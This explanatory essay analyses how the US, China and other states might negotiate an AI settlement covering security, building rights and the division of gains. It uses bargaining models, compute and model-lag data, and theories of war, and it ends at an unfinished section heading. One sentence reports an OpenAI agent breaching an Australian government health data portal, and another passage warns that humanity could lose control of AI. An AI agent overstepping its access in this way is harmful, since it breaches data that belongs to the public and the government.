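# Negotiating an international settlement among states after transformative AI

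## What states would have to settle

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may come to determine which states are rich and which are secure. Governments that expect this have a reason to agree in advance on how to handle the consequences. The most ambitious option is a settlement, a single lasting agreement that covers security, nonproliferation (who may build which AI systems) and the division of the gains. The states negotiating it would be very unequal. One or two would be far ahead in AI, a few would hold something the leaders need, such as chip factories or refined minerals, and most would have neither.

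No authority above these states can enforce a bargain the way courts and police enforce a contract, so a great power that breaks a treaty faces only other states. Forethought's essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses deals that parties can strike only while they do not know who will come out ahead. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.) It argues that reputational damage and one-off sanctions often fail to stop states from breaking a deal when doing so is attractive. Those threats would not deter a state that could gain dominance over everyone else by breaking the deal.

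### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because this definition is based on effects, people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, instead ties the term to a level of intelligence, a "country of geniuses in a data center", which it thinks may be close. Anthropic is an interested party, since it argues for keeping an American lead.

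Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is also the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so an American official who uses the term may mean software already on sale.

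A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Transformative AI might not give anyone such a lead. That depends largely on whether the technology favours attack or defence, which nobody knows yet.

In bargaining theory, a state's disagreement point is what it expects to get without a deal. The bargaining range is the set of terms that every side prefers to its disagreement point. Suppose two states expect a race to give one of them 60% of the income from AI, give the other 20%, and waste the rest. Any split that gives the stronger state more than 60% and the weaker state more than 20% is in the range. An equal split is outside the range, even if it looks fair, because the stronger state would do better by refusing.

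Verification is how each party checks that the others comply. American and Soviet negotiators relied on satellites and on-site inspections for their nuclear arms treaties. Whether anything similar would work for AI depends on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that a nuclear-style regime may suit AI if dangerous systems need substantial resources and physical assets that outsiders can monitor.

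### Security, building rights and gains

Security, in a settlement, means protection against attack and sabotage, whether with missiles or code. It would probably have to cover accidents too, because one country's AI can harm another country without orders from its own government. For example, VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that Australia found that an OpenAI agent (an AI program that acts on its own over many steps) had breached a government health data portal.

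Building rights concern who may train, own and run which systems. A settlement could cap compute, forbid some kinds of system to everyone, or reserve the most capable ones for a few states or a joint body. Without an agreement, the United States decides part of this alone, through export controls. AsiaOne reported that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence in November 2026 was the H200, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called second-tier. It also reported that the Commerce Department moved on 16 November to restrict Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

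States would have to settle how to divide the gains from AI, which are the income it produces and access to the systems and the compute behind them. Two states might agree in advance on their shares of future resources, or a leading state might give others access instead of money.

It would be convenient to negotiate these matters one at a time, but each one affects the price of the others:

- Building rights and gains: a state with a promising AI programme closes it in return for a fixed share of the income from the leader's systems. Without the share, closing the programme is a pure loss. Without the closure, the leader has little reason to pay.
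- Security and building rights: a state that stops building may become unable to defend its networks against a state that continues. It will therefore ask for defensive tools, or for limits on the builder. Forethought recalls that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted *defences*, so that both sides stayed vulnerable and neither gained much from striking first. AI powers might likewise begin by leaving each other some way to disable their systems.
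- Gains and security: a state that lives on income or services from another country's data centres is open to blackmail, because the host can cut it off. It may ask for data centres on its own soil. To the leader that request looks like proliferation, and the parties are back at building rights.

Smaller deals still have some merit. Forethought suggests that agreements with an expiry date, or agreements limited to certain kinds of resources, would be easier to enforce. But a deal on one matter leaves the other two available as means of pressure. A state that signs away its right to build without a written agreement on income has already given up its strongest leverage.

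### Before a lead, during it and after a victory

The timing of a negotiation matters because what each state could expect without a deal changes over time. Before any state leads, each can imagine losing. Forethought compares this to home insurance, which can benefit both owner and insurer only if they agree to it before lightning strikes the house. Two powers that both fear ending up with almost nothing could accept fixed shares for the same reason. But they would be deciding before either knew what AI income will be worth or how its own values will change, and before anyone had tried the tools for monitoring and enforcement.

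Once one state leads but the others could still stop it, the bargain depends more on threats. The leader expects to do well without a deal, so it asks for more. The other states can still withhold minerals or chipmaking equipment, or sabotage data centres, and can offer not to. If the lead keeps growing, these threats weaken every month, which gives the other states reason to settle quickly, but also to strike while they can. The leader has reason to wait, unless it takes the danger of a strike seriously.

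Once one state has gained a decisive strategic advantage, there is little to negotiate, because without a deal it would get almost everything and the other states almost nothing. It might still share, out of principle or because willing partners are easier to govern than resentful ones, but the others could not force it to share or to keep a promise. Forethought outlines a scenario in which states make no early deals, one of them gains this advantage, and the others end up with nothing.

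This sequence assumes that someone eventually wins. In Forethought's main example, the United States and China both understand that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage if they make no deal. But if defence keeps pace with attack, the middle situation could last indefinitely, and bargaining over AI would look much like ordinary diplomacy between unequal powers.

Even if the assumption holds, governments may not be able to tell how far along they are. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. A government that judges its rival by public releases will tend to overestimate how much time it has.

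### How unequal states are in late 2026

Late 2026 seems to be early in the period when one state leads but others could still stop it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that the United States has the advantage in AI but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. The US lead is largest in compute and much smaller in the quality of the best models, while China has the advantage in some of the materials used to make chips.

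Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI puts the world total at 17.1 million, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, found that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips and China held 15%, while Germany, Japan and France played marginal roles. Companies own most of this hardware. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If an American president promised another country a share of compute, most of that compute would belong to these five companies.

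ChinaTalk, citing the think tank IFP, reports that the top American AI developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips* gives 16 as the ratio between the two countries. That is hard to reconcile with the May 2025 shares, which imply a ratio of five to one. The American share may have grown since then, but the figure seems safer to use as a comparison between developers.

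Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 despite American export controls, about a third of the country's total. The plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That careful outsiders cannot narrow this range, even though chips are physical objects and a few companies make nearly all of them, suggests that verification would be difficult.

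The best models are much closer in capability than in the compute behind them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Intelligence Index. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led public models on the index with 65 points, and the top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, so these scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

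For bargaining, the lag in time is more informative than the gap in points because it indicates how long a leader could expect to stay ahead. Epoch AI has done the most systematic work and found an average lag of seven months. Most other estimates are close to that, though not all of them measure the same thing.

| Lag | What the estimate compares | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Chinese models and the American frontier | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
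| 6 to 7 months | One pair of models, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | Tom's Hardware, second-hand |
| 6.5 months | The best Chinese and American models, across dozens of tests | Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| About 9 months | A seven-month lag plus two months for unreleased American models | Late 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Up to 9 months | A projection for Chinese models under tighter chip rules | November 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
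| 4 months on average | Open-weight and closed models, whatever their country | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure is for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People sometimes mistake it for the Chinese lag because most leading Chinese developers release their models this way. An estimate for a single field can also differ from the general one, and Tom's Hardware reports that recent Chinese models fall especially short in cybersecurity. A lag on cyber tasks alone would matter a great deal for security but less for the division of income.

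Estimates of the lag also vary with the method used. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model seldom matches an American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains that one can compare a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, but one choice overstates the lag and the other understates it. The alternative is to fit smooth curves to both countries' models and measure the distance between the curves.

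Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models depend heavily on the scale. On the November index, the leading Chinese model scored 28% below the leading American one, but some observers think the gap has nearly closed. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7% in April, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), also from October, describes a test in which seven models built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most reached full functional accuracy, so the test cannot show which is more capable, but the Chinese model Kimi K3, from Moonshot, did the job for $11.91, against $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

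The lag also depends on how much access the leader gives others to its models. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by distillation, the training of a model on a stronger one's outputs. ChinaTalk estimates that without this and similar borrowing, China would trail by 13 to 14 months. If so, the United States could roughly double its lead by closing off its models, and China's disagreement point is worse than the present gap suggests. It is uncertain how fully the United States could close them off, since Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its safeguards.

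China can apply pressure in return. It is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of roughly 70%, according to International Energy Agency data cited in *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so even the United States depends on a foreign company for them. Many other states have joined either the American-led Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on supply chains with 26 signatories, or China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 37 members, and Kazakhstan has joined both.

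No full settlement is under negotiation. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and, by Bessent's account, on human involvement in military decisions. The military understanding does not appear in any written statement from their November summit, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither step covers building rights or the division of gains. President Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

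Talks among larger groups of states have moved slowly even on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding rules. Most countries at the conference supported work toward a treaty, but it decides by consensus, so any one country could block it.

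## When both sides gain from a deal

A state racing for AI faces a gamble, since it might win or lose. Much of the theoretical case for an early settlement depends on how much states would give up to avoid that gamble. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a party values exactly as much as the gamble. For a risk-averse party, this is less than the gamble's average payoff.

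Forethought gives an example with two parties and two equally likely futures. In one future the first party has 100 units of resources and the second has 25, and in the other they swap places. Both value resources by their square root, so extra units matter less to a party that already has many. Without a deal, each party's expected value is the average of 10 and 5, which is 7.5, the same as the value of a guaranteed 56.25 units. The total in either future is 125 units, so if the parties agree to share equally, each gets 62.5 for certain, which both prefer to the gamble.

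The surplus is what remains of the total after each side receives its certainty equivalent. Here it is 125 minus 112.5, or 12.5 units. The gain comes entirely from removing risk, not from creating new resources. Such a deal exists whenever two risk-averse parties face risks that do not move exactly together.

### A race for 10,000 units

Forethought's main model applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. Each holds 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both states know the odds and agree on them. Both also value resources by their logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth the same, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

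On this scale, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the United States wins, the race is worth 4p to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. The certainty equivalents are 10⁴ᵖ and 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ units of resources. At even odds, each is 100 units, so the two states together need only 200 of the 10,000 units to be as well off as in the race, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. An even split would give each state 5,000 units, fifty times its certainty equivalent.

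| Leader's odds of winning | Leader's certainty equivalent | Follower's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 70% | 631 | 15.8 | 9,353 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

As the leader's odds of winning rise, the surplus from a deal falls slowly at first and then quickly. A leader with 80% odds would still accept less than a fifth of the total, but at 99% it would refuse anything below 91%. Both states prefer an even split to racing only while neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. Above that, there is still a deal that both prefer until the leader is almost certain to win, but it becomes very lopsided.

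These results depend on the enormous gap between what the winner and the loser get. Suppose defence keeps pace with attack well enough that the winner would get 9,000 units and the loser 1,000. At even odds, the gamble would be worth 3,000 units to each side, and the surplus would fall from 9,800 to 4,000. States that expect to survive a defeat reasonably intact have less reason to insure against it.

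### What waiting costs

Forethought argues that the two states should sign as early as they can, whatever the current odds. Neither can expect their shared odds to rise or fall on average. If both expected the American chance to rise from 80% to 85% by next year, they would already put it at 85%. News will still move the odds, and because the surplus is concave in the odds, a move towards certainty reduces the surplus more than an equal move towards even odds increases it. The expected surplus therefore shrinks with time.

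Suppose the United States has an 80% chance today, and news next year will move it to either 70% or 90% with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units now. Next year it will be 9,353 if the chance falls to 70% or 6,016 if it rises to 90%, an average of 7,685.

That drop of 724 units overstates what the states lose by waiting, because they still have 10,000 units to divide whenever they sign. Waiting changes only how risky the terms are. If the two always shared the surplus equally, the United States would get 5,789 units by signing today and either 5,308 or 6,989 by signing next year. The average for next year is 6,148, so the leader has a reason to hold out.

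But the follower can offer the leader more to sign now. With logarithmic values, the United States would be just as happy with a guaranteed 6,091 units today as with waiting, and China would be just as happy with 3,759. Those amounts add up to about 150 units less than the total, so any deal today that gives the United States between 6,091 and 6,241 units is better for both than waiting. China would get at least 300 units less than from an equal division of today's surplus, but it would avoid the risk of worse terms.

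A gain of 150 units in 10,000 is modest. The stronger reason for haste is that a delayed deal may never happen, in which case the states lose the whole surplus. The argument also holds only if both governments have the same information and learn from it in the same way. A government with a secret programme may expect good news that its rival does not, so it could rationally prefer to wait.

### Dividing the surplus

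At 90% odds, the leader could end up with anything from 3,981 to 9,997 units in a deal that both sides prefer to the race. The best-known method for picking one point in such a range comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, started from conditions that a bargain between rational parties should meet:

- No other available bargain would make both parties better off.
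- If the parties' situations are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- If other options disappear but the chosen bargain remains available, the parties still choose it.

Nash also assumed that the scale on which each party measures its own satisfaction is arbitrary, so doubling one party's numbers doesn't change which bargain is chosen. He proved that the only rule consistent with all his assumptions is to choose the bargain that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal.

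If the leader receives x units in the 90% case, it gains log x − 3.6 over racing, and the follower gains log(10,000 − x) − 0.4. The product of the two gains is greatest when the leader gets about 8,847 units and the follower about 1,153. At 99% odds the same calculation gives 9,847 and 153, and at even odds it gives 5,000 each. Each side's share stays close to its odds of winning, though the leader's is slightly lower.

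Splitting the surplus equally at 90% odds would leave the leader only 6,989 units. Nash's rule produces equal gains in money when both sides value money linearly, which they do not here. The follower expects so little from the race that its first few hundred units are worth a great deal to it, which weakens its bargaining position. The result is not very sensitive to the choice of rule. A rule that gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for would leave the leader about 8,490 units.

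Nash assumed bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also considered only cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. But a state that can sabotage a rival's data centres or withhold refined minerals can make the rival worse off if there is no deal, and so improve its own terms before talks begin. 8,847 units is therefore a useful benchmark for equally skilled bargainers with fixed odds, but it would be a poor forecast of a real negotiation.

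### Overconfident and ambitious states

So far both governments have agreed on the odds. If each relies on its own estimate instead, the model still allows a deal even when both are quite overconfident. When both states give themselves a 90% chance, each demands 3,981 units, for a total of less than 8,000. Even a leading state that gives itself a 99% chance could reach a deal with a rival that gives itself as much as 73%. But if both give themselves more than 92.5%, each demands more than half, and no split satisfies both.

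The tolerance comes from logarithmic utility, which makes states very cautious. A state that values resources linearly considers 10,000 units twice as good as 5,000, so its certainty equivalent is its average payoff. At 90% odds, it demands 9,000 units. If only the leader values resources this way, the surplus falls from 6,016 units to just under 1,000. If both states do, their demands add up to the total at any odds, so they gain nothing from dividing it in advance.

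It is hard to know how real governments would compare. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be prosperous and safe would probably get most of what it wants from the first part of the 10,000 units. One that wants to spread an ideology as widely as possible, or to settle other star systems, may have a use for every unit.

Parties with different attitudes to risk can also gain from a deal when nobody knows how large the total will be. In an example from Forethought, two parties will own either 100 units of resources each or 10 units each, with equal probability. One values resources linearly and the other, which is more cautious, values them logarithmically. The cautious party agrees to give the other 30 units in the rich future in return for 8 in the poor one. Its certainty equivalent (the guaranteed amount it would value as much as the gamble) rises from 31.6 to 35.5 units, while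 the other party's average rises from 55 to 66. Similarly, if two states differ only in their attitude to risk, the less cautious one could insure the other against AI producing less wealth than hoped.

A desire to rule for its own sake is harder to accommodate, because two states cannot both have sole control. The model can include this desire as an extra reward for the winner. If each state has an even chance of winning, a deal remains possible unless each values ruling as much as multiplying its resources by more than 2,500. But a leading state with a 90% chance of winning refuses every offer if it values ruling as much as tripling its resources. An ambitious state is therefore much easier to bargain with before it gets far ahead.

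A leading state that will not share power may still agree to something narrower. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that could prove compliance with rules about their own use, or enforce those rules. It describes guarantees that AI development will not significantly change the current balance of power as a big ask. As an alternative, it considers a sovereignty guarantee, in which a state promises that its AI development will not threaten other states' security, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents, and keeps most of the benefits. In the model, this guarantees the loser a minimum outcome. Raising the loser from 1 unit to 100 takes about 1% of the total from the winner, yet on the logarithmic scale it gives the loser half the value of winning outright. The promise would be hard to check, since new technologies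 could threaten deterrents in ways that the treaty's negotiators did not foresee.

### When the race itself does damage

In Forethought's model, the race destroys nothing and someone always collects the full 10,000 units. Real races could be much worse for both sides. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that at most one party could win and that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. It also warns that a race would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions while they feared a shift in the balance of power.

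Shared dangers make a deal worth more even to states that do not mind risk. Suppose two states that value resources linearly are racing for 10,000 units, with a 90% and a 10% chance of winning if the race ends safely. If the race also has a 20% chance of leaving each state with a single unit, they would demand about 7,200 and 800 units in a deal. That leaves about 2,000 units to divide, compared with none if there were no shared danger.

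Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyses a game in which two states choose between racing and pausing. In the main example, each state values survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4. Each expects half the value of control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. Racing costs each state 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each state's expected payoff is therefore 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 gain from pausing, and lower development costs account for the other 0.6. These inputs are illustrative, and Gan states that no evidence guides the values for survival and control.

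The gain from a deal also limits what states will pay to monitor each other, so a deal that would otherwise benefit both may fail because the monitoring needed for either to trust it costs too much. In Gan's example, a pause becomes harder to police as compute accumulates, because a secret programme could catch up faster. By month 24, paying for enough monitoring would leave each state with about 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from racing, so both would refuse.

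In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a pause on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Whether the states race depends on how bad they consider catastrophe compared with losing, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how certain they are that anyone can build superintelligence. If both consider catastrophe far worse than defeat, each pauses whatever the other does. If they consider catastrophe less severe, both may prefer a mutual pause but race because each fears that the other will. If they fear defeat more than catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome.

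Roussel and colleagues find the temptation to race strongest when the two states are nearly level. This is compatible with Forethought's finding that the surplus is largest at even odds. Forethought's surplus measures what the states would gain from a deal that both could rely on, while Roussel and colleagues examine what each would do without a binding promise. Nearly level states would gain the most from a reliable deal, but without one, each has the most to fear from trusting its rival to hold back.

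### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

There is also a moral argument for early deals. The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if such people maximise their expected utility, the arrangement they all prefer maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility. The philosopher John Rawls thought that they would instead protect whoever ends up worst off.

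Forethought compares an early deal to a negotiation between two powers before either knows which will win. Each might lose, so each has a selfish reason to want decent terms for the loser. Once they know the winner, the terms depend mostly on power. Early deals also make it less likely that a single autocrat imposes one set of values on everybody, leaving them nowhere else to go.

The comparison with the veil of ignorance is imperfect, as Forethought acknowledges, because the powers already know a good deal about their positions. The comparison is weaker still for the rest of the world. The modelled race is between the United States and China, and all 10,000 units go to them. Uncertainty about which of them will win gives neither a selfish reason to provide for countries outside the race, such as Brazil and Nigeria.

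The main objection to early deals is that the uncertainty that makes them possible also makes them easy to get wrong. Governments may regret the terms later, but regret doesn't always show that a deal was a mistake. Buying fire insurance is sensible even if the house never burns down. It is a mistake, however, to sell something without understanding what is being given up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. A poor state could make the same mistake on a national scale if it sold its claim on future AI income in return for aid this year.

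AI might also make such mistakes permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes treaties that automated systems enforce indefinitely, even if both parties come to regret them. Getting the original terms right matters more as enforcement becomes more reliable.

An expiry date is the simplest safeguard. Forethought suggests a first deal could cover only resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. But a state that has pulled ahead by the expiry date will demand better terms, and both states may race beforehand to strengthen their positions. Such a deal therefore insures them only against a loss within the first 20 years.

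Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds a similar problem with time limits on AI development. Developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to resume at full speed. Finke proposes a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far. That would give the other signatories some chance to respond if a state outside the agreement began to catch up.

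Another safeguard is a cap on how much anyone can sign away. Forethought proposes one for individuals and gives 10% of a person's eventual claim on future resources as an example. States could similarly divide only part of the total. In the even-odds model, suppose the two powers share 1,000 units equally and race for the other 9,000. The winner ends up with 9,500 and the loser with 500. Each side values this gamble at about 2,180 units, compared with 100 when there is no deal. If states are as cautious as the model's logarithmic scale assumes, splitting a tenth of the resources evenly gives them nearly four-fifths of the benefit of splitting everything evenly.

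The hardest safeguard to design is a right to cancel. Courts can already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake. Forethought would allow broader grounds. The parties would agree in advance on a future AI model to decide whether a deal was badly conceived given what they could have known. International law gives states much narrower grounds. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, if the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations still to come. Winning the race should not qualify, since a power-sharing deal anticipates that one side will win. Any looser clause would need to exclude winning explicitly, or the winner could cancel the deal just when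 the loser needed its protection.

Several readers of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post summarising the argument (Forethought and finm, 2026), suggested different deals. OscarD preferred a joint superintelligence in which both powers have influence, because two separate camps might threaten or fight each other as they expand into space. Michael Dickens replied that states able to cooperate that much should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to do it safely. Such an agreement would address the danger of the race directly, whereas a promise to divide the gains might leave both sides building as fast as before.

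Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser successors to work out fair terms. This would greatly reduce the risk of choosing bad numbers. But it would also leave a cautious state without a definite minimum, which is the main thing such a state gets from signing early in Forethought's model.

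## Why a deal may fail or not hold

A surplus gives states a reason to agree, but they may still fail to. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when war destroys lives and wealth. Both sides would do better to accept the likely result in advance and avoid those losses. A state's expected gain from war doesn't explain much, because its opponent could have offered it a similar gain without fighting. A good explanation has to show what stopped the two sides from finding or trusting the better bargain.

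Fearon sets aside irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He finds three reasons why the remaining governments might fight rather than settle. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a bargain, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

### Bluffing and hidden strength

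A government knows more than its rivals about its own forces and how much it would risk over an issue. It could tell them, but a state that would back down has the same reason to threaten war as one that would fight. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to bluster whatever it intended. Mobilising troops is more convincing, but only because it creates a risk of war that a bluffing state would be less willing to run.

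A state that doesn't know its rival's strength also has to guess how much to offer. A generous offer is more likely to succeed but leaves less for the state that makes it, so the best offer usually carries some risk of refusal (Powell 2006, *War as a Commitment Problem*).

Suppose the leading AI power claims to have an unreleased model that can do most AI research on its own, and demands 90% of future gains. Its rival knows the leader would claim this either way, so it asks for proof. But proving an advantage can require revealing information that weakens it. Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a plan built on it. Explaining the plan might have persuaded Russia to compromise,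 but it would also have helped Russia defeat the plan.

A state may struggle to prove how capable its AI is without losing some of its advantage. It could show that its models find flaws in foreign networks by disclosing some of the flaws, but the rival would then repair them. It could let the rival's experts question a model, but they could train their own model on the answers. Solutions to open mathematical problems would be safer to share, and anyone could check them, but they would provide little evidence of the state's cyberattack or weapons capabilities. A strong state may also prefer to look weak, especially if showing its strength would invite sabotage.

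Specialists disagree about how much danger comes from uncertainty itself. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's case depends heavily on transparency, but a close race gives both sides more reason to keep secrets.

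Better information does not always preserve peace. Powell points out that Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made concessions partly for that reason. War came as Britain grew more confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

### Prizes that states cannot share

Two states cannot both have sole control of the first superintelligence. Fearon thinks such indivisible stakes rarely explain a war, because states can usually link the dispute to other issues or compensate the side that gives way. The state without control might receive income, compute or security guarantees.

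Even without compensation, the two states could toss a coin for the prize. If a war would give each an even chance of winning and destroy part of the prize's value, a coin toss offers the same odds and destroys nothing. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is commitment. The state that loses the toss can keep building, or attack before the winner has finished, and both know this beforehand. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's account to AI and also identifies commitment problems as the larger source of danger.

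### A promise the stronger state would break

A commitment problem can arise even when both governments know everything about each other. The simplest case is an advantage from striking first. Suppose each state would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 30% if it defended, and each would suffer losses from a war equal to a tenth of what they are fighting over. A deal would have to give each state at least 60% to keep it from attacking, which is impossible. An equal split would be better for both than a war, but neither could trust the other not to attack. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. He thinks it more plausible that it narrows the range of workable deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

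He thinks preventive war is more common. In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. This example adapts the model Fearon and Powell use. Two states divide one unit of income in each of four periods. One state is weakening because its rival's AI is improving. It has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance from the next period on. War costs the weakening state 0.1 units once, and the winner takes all income from then on.

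If the weakening state fights now, it can expect half of the four units, minus the 0.1 cost of war, or 1.9 units. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole first unit. After that, a war over the remaining three units would be worth only 10% of 3, minus 0.1, or 0.2 units, and the rising state has no reason to give it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 units, so the weakening state fights.

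An equal split in every period would give the weakening state 2 units, which is better than war. The rising state would also prefer this split to a war that reduced its payoff by 0.1, and would willingly promise it today. But from the second period on, the rising state could cut the other's share to almost nothing without provoking an attack. The weakening state can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the promise.

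If the chance of winning falls only to 40%, a war over the last three units is still worth 1.1 units. Peace can then yield 2.1 units, and the deal holds. In this example, the deal fails if the chance of winning falls below one in three.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the weakening state's chance of winning a war falls in equal steps from 50% to about 37%, then 23%, then 10%, peace can give it 2.0 units. It ends up as weak as in the first case, but the rising state can compensate it along the way, while it is still strong enough to insist on compensation. Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising state can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus from avoiding war. In the first case, if each side loses 0.1 units by fighting, that amount grows by 0.7 units, from 1.9 to 2.6, while the surplus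 is only 0.2.

The example assumes that both states know the odds, value income linearly and care as much about later income as present income. It also assumes that nobody can enforce a promise and that the rising state makes take-it-or-leave-it offers after the shift. Powell's limit on credible promises is looser than the one used here. A rising state that would also lose 0.1 by fighting might give up as much as 0.4 of the last three units instead of 0.2. Peace would then yield up to 1.4 units in the first case and 2.3 in the second, which changes neither result.

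Two other assumptions are harder to defend for AI. Sabotage that only delays a rival's programme does not win all future income, so it would be worth much less than 1.9 units. And the weaker state's chances may not collapse if it has nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would enable neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Nobody could test such a strike realistically, and the defender could use decoys, unpredictable movements and systems cut off from any network. If he is right, nuclear powers have less reason for preventive war, but Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could still prompt an attack, even if the strike is not technically feasible.

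Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. Powell cites disputes over Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the territory would be stronger in the next dispute. Compute is similar, because a leader that hands over a large share of its chips gives its rival leverage to demand more.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

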